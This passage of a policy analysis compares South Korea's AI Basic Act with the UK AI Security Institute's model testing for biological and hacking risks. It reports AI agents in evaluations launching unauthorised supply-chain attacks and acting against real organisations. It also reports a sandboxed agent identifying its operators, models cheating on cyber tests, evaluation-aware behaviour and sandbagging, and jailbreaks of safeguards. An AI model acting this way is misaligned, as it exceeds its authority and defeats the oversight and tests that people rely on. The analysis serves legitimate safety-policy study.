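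Lawyers have described the entry test in incompatible ways. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) treats 10^26 FLOP as enough by itself. Baker Botts, writing about the 2025 drafts, says systems count as frontier or high-risk if they are above that figure "or otherwise designated", which would let officials add a smaller model. It also says the draft safety notice combines the figure with additional risk-based criteria.

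The final Decree requires more than computation. Shin & Kim, citing its Article 24, join three conditions with "and":

1. Training took a cumulative total of at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. The AI applies cutting-edge technology.
3. It is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, states that a system must meet all three conditions, and describes the last more fully, as a feared impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade body that takes part in the ministry's review of the Act, lists the same three conditions in its August 2026 comments to MSIT. A couple of pages later, however, BSA writes as if crossing the compute threshold were sufficient. Cooley drew on the legislative notice that came before the final text, which probably explains why its account differs.

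The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also mistakes the 10^26 figure for a speed in operations per second. No computer comes close to that speed, so the rule would cover nothing if read that way.

### What the "and" does

Article 32 applies only to models that meet all of the conditions, including the compute threshold. MSIT therefore cannot use it to regulate a model below the threshold, such as a small one tuned on virology papers, however much information about pathogens the model can provide. Whether compute is a good measure of danger is much disputed.

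A model above the compute threshold can still fall outside Article 32 if it stops meeting either of the other two conditions. One is that the model be "cutting-edge", which depends on what other models exist. A model that is cutting-edge in 2026 may be ordinary in 2028, and its developer could then argue that Article 32 no longer applies, although the model would be just as useful to a poisoner. It would arguably be more dangerous, since more people would have found ways around its safeguards.

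The last condition is partly circular. A company must assess its model's risks if the model is likely to have a widespread and serious impact, but it can hardly know that without first assessing the risks. Careful developers will do the assessment and comply, but the condition gives others an excuse to skip it, at least until the ministry disagrees.

That condition is still the part of the Act that comes closest to covering CBRN weapons and hacking. An epidemic or a long blackout would have a widespread and serious effect on life and physical safety, and the three conditions don't require the harm to come from a listed use or from the developer's intended customer. Similarly, 김 writes that the government considers computation, technical level and the likely extent of harm together, instead of looking only at what an AI is used for. So a very large model that gives real help with a pathogen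 should fall under Article 32, even though no item in Article 2 covers it.

MSIT does not seem to have published a list of models that meet the test. The most likely candidates are the largest American models, so the Act's reach beyond Korea's borders matters in practice. Korean developers may well stay below the threshold for a while. The ministry chose the figure after looking at overseas rules, including an American standard that uses the same number.

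### The safety notice

Article 32 leaves the method of compliance to an MSIT notice. In August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, the ministry was still consulting on the draft notice. BSA's comments quote the draft at some length, but BSA is an interested party because its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

According to BSA, the draft defines risk as the possibility that AI will infringe on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights at any point in its life cycle, together with the severity of the potential harm. A safety incident occurs when "a failure of the AI or the like" causes such a risk to materialise or seriously harms public safety. Both definitions classify dangers by the harm to people rather than by a model's capabilities, and neither mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking.

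General wording does not go out of date when someone thinks of a new attack. But a company can't learn from those definitions which abilities to test for. It could thoroughly document biased answers and wrong medical advice without ever testing whether its model would help someone make a toxin.

The word "failure" creates a further problem, because a model that gives a terrorist correct instructions has not malfunctioned. A sensible official would say that its safeguards failed, or rely on the phrase "or the like". A company's lawyer could still argue that misuse by a customer is not a failure of the AI.

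Covered companies would have to report an incident in stages:

| Stage | Deadline in the draft | Content |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 24 hours after the company becomes aware of the incident | That the incident has happened |
| Second report | 7 days after the first report | The initial response |
| Final report | 15 days after the first report | Cause, extent of the damage, removal of remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a repeat |

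This is fast compared with California's rules. BSA, a trade body, points out that California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and requires a report within 24 hours only when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. BSA wants a longer first deadline and no fixed date for the final report. Removing the fixed date seems fair, because a company that is still trying to stop an attack may not know its cause within two weeks. The case for a longer first deadline is weaker, because a ministry that hears about an autonomous attack after two weeks can do very little about it.

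A recent Australian case suggests how the definitions might work. 김 reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and that the government thought the disclosure insufficient. If a covered model did this to a Korean ministry, its developer might have to report it even if nobody died. BSA notes that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy and property, and an intruder in a government database could easily violate privacy. BSA complains that this breadth makes the duty unclear, but it also makes the duty useful for hacking incidents in which nobody dies.

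BSA would limit reportable incidents to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. Its best argument is that companies will assess fewer risks if they have to report every risk that materialises. That could happen, but BSA's limit would exclude near misses in which a model escapes its test environment and does no damage. A government worried about AI hacking should want reports of these escapes more than reports of most other incidents.

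If a substantial modification brings a model within Article 32, the draft also makes whoever modified it responsible for all the duties. Computation used for fine-tuning (further training on chosen material) counts towards the total, but computation that did not really contribute to performance may be left out. BSA objects that "substantially" is undefined, and that the modifying company would have to answer for early training it never saw, while the original developer, still below the threshold, would owe nothing. It asks MSIT to limit the modifier's duties to the risks of its own changes. That request is fair, but granting it would leave no one responsible for a dangerous ability already present in the original model.

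### What the Korean AI Safety Institute tests

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, and one article of the Act is devoted to it. The draft decree assigned it to verify technical safety, according to a November 2025 report in Asia Business Daily. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, described its work in an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

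The institute has evaluated models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products are built on. It also helped assess AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly began using them, and studied the safety of agents with a Singaporean research body. A national institute is well suited to much of this work. The director points out that a model can be safe in English and less safe in Korean, so a good score from an American laboratory doesn't show how the model will behave in Korean. Safeguards against weapons questions could also be weaker in Korean, and foreign testers would have difficulty noticing.

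The account of the institute's first two years does not include testing a foreign frontier model before its release. The director says the main unsolved problem is access, since companies do not let the institute test a model just because it wants to. He thinks solving this will take a mixture of better testing skills, diplomacy and law. The lack of access limits Article 32 considerably, because the ministry can receive a company's own account of its risks, but the institute, which has the expertise to check that account, may not get to see the model.

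According to the director, a good hacking evaluation would give an AI agent tools in a simulated environment and follow it from finding a weakness, through getting into the system, to reaching its goal. Older tests set models separate security puzzles. The new runs are long and have to be repeated, so they need far more computing power and money. They are also risky, and the institute has asked the government for a facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test models without the damage spreading. Models under evaluation have already attacked real systems elsewhere, so this looks like a minimum requirement.

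The director mentions chemical weapons only briefly in the interview. He says that judging whether an AI helps someone make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted, and that the institute cannot do everything. He would like private firms to specialize in separate fields and the institute to help them reach an international standard. This is sensible for teenage addiction, but firms testing whether an AI helps people build weapons would have to handle information that states normally keep secret. The interview does not cover how Korea would vet these firms.

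The institute provides evidence but cannot approve or stop a release. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function.

### Bills about hacking

Several members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, by 안's count. Three of the bills dealt with the security of AI systems or attacks by those systems.

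Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced the most relevant bill on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks adequate safety management for high-risk models or an adequate system for responding to cyber threats. This slightly understates Article 32, which does impose safety management on some large models. But the sponsors are right that the high-impact list does not help, and the power to designate models could cover a dangerous one below the compute threshold. Officials would still have to find such models, which the institute's trouble with access could make harder.

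In June, Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party proposed requiring companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This would help against an agent that breaks into a system while trying to finish a legitimate task. In July, a party colleague, Chae Hyun-il, proposed security reviews and access controls for AI in public bodies, which would protect the state as a customer. In early August, seven of the nine bills were before the science committee and two were still at the public notice stage.

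The changes that did become law had other purposes. The amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026 renamed the national AI committee, defined training data and gave AI research institutes a legal basis, among other things, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. A follow-up amendment to the Decree, due to take effect in July, dealt with public procurement and with people who have difficulty using AI, such as farmers and jobseekers, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

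On 21 August the South Korean government adopted new national AI ethics principles. According to a summary on the developers' forum PyTorchKR, a footnote to their rationale refers to a developer's disclosure that a model had reached external systems during an evaluation. The principles are not binding and are meant to guide the ethics codes that other bodies write for particular fields.

The study group that MSIT set up in March to consider reforms to the Act may produce a more consequential response. It began drafting articles in September, and the subjects under review include agents and physical AI (robots and similar machines), according to 이 (2026), *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. BSA expects the group to consider whether cumulative computation is still the right test, whether the duties should apply to models or to finished systems, and which companies should bear them. In November the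 national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws, including this one, before writing new ones. If South Korea adds a rule on hacking capability for civilian models, it will therefore probably add it to the AI Basic Act.

### The ministry's case for a light law

The Act is meant to build an AI industry as well as regulate it, and MSIT never set out to write a law about catastrophic risk. In the index of the current text at KLRI (2026), the state institute that translates Korean statutes, the chapter on developing technology and industry has seventeen articles, on subjects from start-ups to data centres. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten, including Article 32.

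The reasons are economic. The government's AI action plan of February 2026 presents AI as the key to returning the economy to growth, and aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. When MSIT presented its draft decree in September 2025, it promised "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. A year later, when alarm about AI hacking was much greater, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, still argued for developing AI responsibly rather than slowing down. South Korea is trying to catch up with the United States and China, two much larger rivals, and a strict rule that held back its own developers would not stop a dangerous model from arriving from either country.

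MSIT did resist industry on one point. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the Act's duties and kept the decree largely as drafted, though it promised to enforce it flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Keeping the duties in law lets companies prepare and allows a later government to enforce them without a new statute.

### Too blunt, or too soft

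The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, supports the law's industrial provisions but thinks its regulatory provisions undermine them. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticises "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. The Korean edition describes the compute threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact category as process-based duties that add paperwork but do little to hold companies accountable.

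ITIF published this criticism before the final Decree. The Decree's extra conditions answer part of it, since a model is no longer covered because of its size alone, but they also make the trigger vaguer. The Decree does less to answer the point about paperwork. Unless somebody sets a standard for how much risk is acceptable, a company can identify risks, assess them and file the results on time without making its model any less likely to write an exploit. The parts of the draft notice that BSA quotes contain no such standard.

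Min makes the opposite criticism in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for IAPP about the draft decree. A good deal of evidence supports the title's charge. The high-impact category was empty when the law took effect, the safety notice was still a draft that summer, fines are on hold, and the national testing institute depends on companies to give it access.

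A slow start like this may be harmless for hiring or lending, since regulators can tighten the rules as cases turn up. They have less time to do so for weapons and hacking, which makes Min's complaint more serious here than ITIF's concern about the cost of assessments. A company able to use 10^26 FLOP on training can afford to test whether its model helps with pathogens and exploits. South Korea has gone further than China by making risk assessment a legal duty for some of the largest models, but it has not yet told their developers, in the three conditions or the draft definitions, to look for these abilities.

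## The United Kingdom: a state institute that tests models by agreement

South Korea imposes legal duties on the developers of some very large models, but its testing institute must ask for access. The United Kingdom also has a testing institute, AISI, but no British statute lists high-risk uses of AI or requires developers to assess their models. The government relies on AISI and on developers' consent to find out how a new model could help a poisoner or a hacker.

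### How Britain got an institute but no statute

The Conservative government set the direction in March 2023 with a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. The financial regulator would deal with a bank's lending model, and the medicines regulator with a diagnostic tool. Parliament didn't have to draw up a list of sensitive uses, but this approach left the same gap as a list would, because no regulator is responsible for a chatbot that can give users dangerous information about viruses. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the regulators also need far more money, expertise and power to do their existing work.

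Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, to examine the most capable models. It opened in November 2023, the month he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers and plans for an office in San Francisco, near the companies it needed to persuade.

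Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of those companies. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs concluded that nobody could reasonably see the role as a reward for his decisions in office, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*.

The Conservative government chose not to pass a statute. Labour's 2024 manifesto then promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election that July but had still not passed such a law two years later, when Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urged the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, to deliver the promise.

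### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the United States, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Developers from these three countries rarely sign the same safety text.

Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. These promises apply whatever customers use the model for, including weapons and hacking. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and no government can enforce them.

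Under the commitments, companies should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent testers and their home governments. Most frontier developers are based in the United States. AISI could therefore cite the Seoul text when it asked for access to a model, but an American company could refuse without breaking the commitments.

### From safety to security

The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In his letter to Parliament about the change, *Letter AI Security Institute*, he also raised the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from human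 attackers.

Along with its new name, the institute gained a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took this as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where the systems' own weaknesses could endanger national security. That worry about military AI is fair, but it has little to do with whether AISI should test a chatbot for knowledge of pathogens.

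In practice, the institute changed less than the announcement implied. It was already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities in May 2024, and it kept studying political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots after the name change.

### Why MI5 wants the tests

In his annual threat speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). The change he feared on bioweapons had not yet happened, but he said terrorists were already exploiting AI to improve their ability to attack (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026).

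McCallum also described the AI Threat Assessment Centre, which MI5 launched in 2026. It brings together security and technical staff at MI5 and draws on AISI's expertise, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

The arrangement makes sense because AISI can try to measure what a new model could teach an attacker, which MI5 can't learn by watching people. A security service tries to find out who wants to attack and whether they can. Making a biological weapon used to require training, colleagues and a laboratory, all of which leave traces. If a chatbot can supply some of the expertise, a loner with no suspicious contacts becomes more dangerous but no easier to spot.

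Few cases of possible misuse are known. In September 2026 Anthropic flagged five instances, over about nine months, in which people had used its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. According to EconoTimes, the company did not claim that any of those users meant harm. That is few for such a widely used product, but the count includes only what one company noticed on its own service.

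### An evaluation from start to finish

To evaluate an unreleased model, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks the developer for access, which the developer is free to refuse. A developer that agrees lets AISI's software send questions and tasks to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, while the model stays on the company's machines. The checkpoint may have different safeguards from the version the public will use. AISI often can't fine-tune the model, so it may miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out with further training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 survey of two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems, describes these terms.

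The simplest tests are question sets. AISI wrote two private ones, for chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions about matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique. To establish a baseline, it gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that beats these experts may therefore still get many answers wrong. Other AI models do much of the grading, and AISI says it still has to improve how it checks them.

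AISI uses longer tasks to test whether a model can apply what it knows. It asks the model for a full laboratory protocol, the written steps of an experiment, and marks the result out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to check that those with high marks worked.

AISI tests hacking ability with separate puzzles and with long simulated attacks of the kind the Korean institute's director recommends. In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The long attacks take place in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers.

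AISI also runs uplift studies with human volunteers. These tests come closest to measuring whether AI helps people build weapons, and they are presumably the slowest, since volunteers have to be recruited and sometimes taught to work safely in a laboratory.

Then AISI tests the safeguards. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer requests it should refuse. A jailbreak is "universal" if it works across a wide range of harmful requests. A model's capability does not show how well its safeguards work, because a model that can provide detailed information about toxins may still reliably refuse to do so.

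AISI works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, ideally before release. It also works with the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which turns some of the results into advice for businesses. AISI publishes only some of its results. The Trends Report doesn't name the models it covers, and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. In 2026 it published cyber evaluations of named models, but by the end of October its blog had no comparable biology evaluation. Naming the chatbot that gives the best help with viruses would help people who want to cause harm, but this secrecy means outsiders have to take AISI's biological findings largely on trust.

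### Hacking: from apprentice to whole networks

AISI divides its narrower cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, from technical novice to expert, which normally requires more than ten years of human experience. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed 50% on average, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete an expert-level task.

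Those figures partly depend on how hard the testers try. Two weeks of work on one model's scaffold (the software that supplies it with tools and instructions) raised the model's score by almost ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model could also match its earlier results while processing only about 13% as much text. A patient criminal group could presumably make similar improvements, so a quick test probably understates the danger.

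In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports stronger results on the institute's two cyber ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

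The ranges make the attacker's job easier because the model starts with access to the network and nobody defends it. A well-run bank would have staff and software trying to remove an intruder. AISI says it doesn't know how the results would apply to such a target, and it is adding active defences to its tests. Many small organisations, though, are more like the simulated network than the bank.

AISI had already tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which did worse than the one that completed both ranges. A developer can thus make a model noticeably better at hacking without launching a new product, so a single test before release can go out of date quickly.

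### Why eight months became 4.7

AISI summarises its cyber results in one statistic, the time it takes for the length of the tasks that models can complete alone to double. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need. For example, under its own test conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI's *Trends Report* gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which it published in May. If models can handle a one-hour task now, in a year they would handle tasks of about 2.8 hours at the older rate and almost six hours at the newer one.

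The estimate fell from eight months to 4.7 partly because progress sped up. Developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in late 2024, and these improved faster at hacking than earlier models. The choice of period probably also accounts for some of the drop, because the chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024 and leaves out the slower years. A stricter standard of success can't explain the drop, because the older estimate was eight months whether AISI required a 50% or an 80% success rate.

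| Who made the estimate | When | Doubling time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | November 2025 | About 8 months | Cyber tasks, with data from early 2023 |
| AISI | February 2026, published in May | 4.7 months | Cyber tasks at 80% success, since late 2024 |
| UK ministers, citing AISI | April 2026 | 4 months | "Frontier model capabilities" |
| METR, a research non-profit, by AISI's calculation | May 2026 | 4.2 months | Software tasks at 80% success, since late 2024 |

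The ministers' figure comes from the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. Ministers sent it about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, to tell companies that AISI had found the model substantially better at cyber offence than any it had assessed before. The warning was useful but loosely worded. AISI's estimate is closer to five months than four, and it applies to a narrow set of hacking tasks rather than everything frontier models can do.

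The pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn, so it doesn't depend on one exceptional system. Human experts timed just over a third of the tasks in the suite, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. The pre-Mythos estimate is weakest on the longest tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, while GPT-5.5 completed five every time and solved the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text a model could process.

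A test that a model always passes can't measure how far the model's ability exceeds what the test requires. Both models exceeded the 4.7-month trend, and in May AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By November it leaned towards a faster trend. It wrote in a letter to the prime minister that the strongest models since February had been improving faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

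### When the test goes wrong

In September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being told or authorised to, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models.

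AISI had its own accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, and in October it published an investigation into why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. It has since tightened the security of its test environment and says there is more to do. The incident strengthens the case for the isolated facility that South Korea's institute has requested.

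There had been warning signs in April, when AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Some scores are also less reliable than they look. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it hasn't shown. The opposite problem is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. For the *Trends Report*, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, although a few detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The search could have missed a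 model that sandbagged without revealing it in its reasoning.

### What novices can do with a model

AISI's most striking biological result concerns viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. AISI asked people without the relevant expertise to write a protocol for this. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. AISI gives a range of 2.8 to 7.9 for this figure, probably a 95% confidence interval, so it is unlikely that the models had no effect.

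This result compares odds, not probabilities, so the common description "almost five times likelier" overstates it unless success is rare. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that just over half of the AI group did, which is less than three times the share. By either measure, the effect is much larger than the small or uncertain ones in the early uplift studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed.

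Someone with a written protocol must still do the laboratory work to produce a virus. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard practical tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The *Trends Report* gives neither success rates nor a comparison group for these studies, so they are weaker evidence than the protocol result. The participants who consulted the model most may have succeeded because they were keener and worked more carefully.

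Help with troubleshooting may matter more than the initial instructions, because experiments usually go wrong. On troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who scored 44% in biology. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at giving advice based on photographs, for instance of contaminated lab dishes, so a novice who can't describe a problem can now photograph it instead.

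Models were worse at designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The designer has to identify the right DNA sequences, retrieve them from databases, put them together in the correct order and produce a usable file. AISI tested retrieval in an easier version, where it supplied the database references, and a harder one, where it told the model to find the fragments for a virus without saying which fragments or where to look. Models became good at retrieval even in the harder version, but they struggled with the whole design and made errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

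AISI found this weakness in models released by October 2025, and EconoTimes still cited it in October 2026 as a reason for caution about AI-made weapons. Models were also failing multi-stage cyberattacks at about the time of AISI's finding, but by the following May models had completed them. Ordering fragments correctly looks like the kind of planning at which agents have improved, so the plasmid result may no longer hold.

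AISI's more recent biological work is about controls. In October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool achieves little once its developer has described it in a journal. A companion study found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

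### Safeguards that take seven hours to break

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the effort required varies widely. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got one leading model to answer questions about biological misuse. Doing the same with another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

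Seven hours will probably stop many impulsive people, but not a state or a well-organised group. Biology is one of the most heavily defended areas, partly because a company can block biological requests more strictly without annoying many customers. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship. Resistance depended instead on how much effort the company had put into its defences. A government could therefore make the industry's products much safer by pressing the weaker companies to do what the better ones already do, and AISI can show the weaker companies where their defences fall short. Even the better companies can't treat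 the problem as solved, because in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems.

### The case for testing by agreement

The best argument for the British approach is that AISI measures the danger directly, by giving novices a model and looking at what they produce. Korean officials can establish how much computation went into a model, and Chinese officials can grade the setting in which people use it, but they can't tell from either whether a novice could use the model to make a virus.

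AISI can also change its methods as soon as they stop working. When models began to complete every task in its cyber suite, it started to design harder ones without needing a vote in Parliament or a new decree. It halved its estimate of the doubling time within about three months. South Korea's ministry has taken far longer over its safety notice.

The third advantage is cooperation. A company that gives AISI access to its models gets skilled attackers to test its safeguards before criminals do. If AISI could fine the company for what it found, the two sides would probably communicate through lawyers, and engineers would have reason to show only what the law required. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

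Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting talented engineers to government for less than companies pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. According to The Star, the Trump administration, which is not keen on AI regulation, was considering model-vetting rules in May 2026 that in some ways resembled the British approach.

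These advantages last only as long as the companies cooperate. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports from September 2026 that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. AISI has no statutory power to insist on testing, which a Commons committee criticised in November. A developer can also withhold the model that most needs testing, so good access in the past doesn't guarantee much about the next release.

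### AISI's warning to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave Burnham their own assessment in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

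The letter is mainly about AI systems that help to build their successors. The directors thought that AI was much closer to doing this without human involvement than it had been a few months earlier. But their judgement of safety techniques matters for weapons and hacking too. AISI's approach works best when a test reveals a weakness that the developer knows how to fix. If no adequate fix exists, a good evaluation still informs the government about the danger, but the government can reduce it only by getting the company to delay the model or restrict who uses it.

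Burnham published the letter the next day and quoted from it to a parliamentary committee. He said that AI had assisted a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He proposed an international agreement on human control, transparency and independent verification, and hopes to secure it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

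## What should bring a model under scrutiny: use, computing power or tested capability

Two coding models from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, come close to a controlled experiment on this question. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 by mid-August. According to Zhipu's release page, *GLM-5.3*, both were built on the same base model, produced by the long first stage of training on vast amounts of text, and every improvement came from post-training, the shorter stages that follow. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and its hacking ability grew faster than Zhipu had expected.

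A regulator who classified the two models by use would treat them alike, because people use both to write software. Counting training computation would distinguish them only by the amount that the extra post-training added. Testing would reveal the difference immediately, so it clearly works best here, but no government can test every model, and tests have problems of their own.

### Why use still matters

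Grading by use is proportionate, because it puts the effort where a failure would hurt people and leaves most developers alone.

Often the only difference between good and bad hacking is what it is used for. The exploit a security team writes to prove that a flaw is real may be the same one a thief writes to break in. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, report that trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A capability test can't be used to distinguish those defenders from criminals, because the model would get the same score whoever was using it.

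OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Use is a sensible basis for deciding who gets a dangerous model, but a poor way to discover that a model is dangerous. The companies had to find out which models were that good at exploits before they could restrict them.

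It helps that TC260's grades include a model's level of intelligence. But a general rating could still miss a model whose hacking skills are more advanced than its other abilities, as GLM-5.3's apparently were.

When someone runs a model on a home computer, there is also no hospital, bank or ministry for an official to grade. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That finding is based on general measures of performance, not on hacking tests.

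### Counting the computation

Most estimates of training computation start from a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains the model. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

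"Active" matters because many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. The formula counts only that part.

A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP in training. That is about a third of South Korea's threshold of 10^26.

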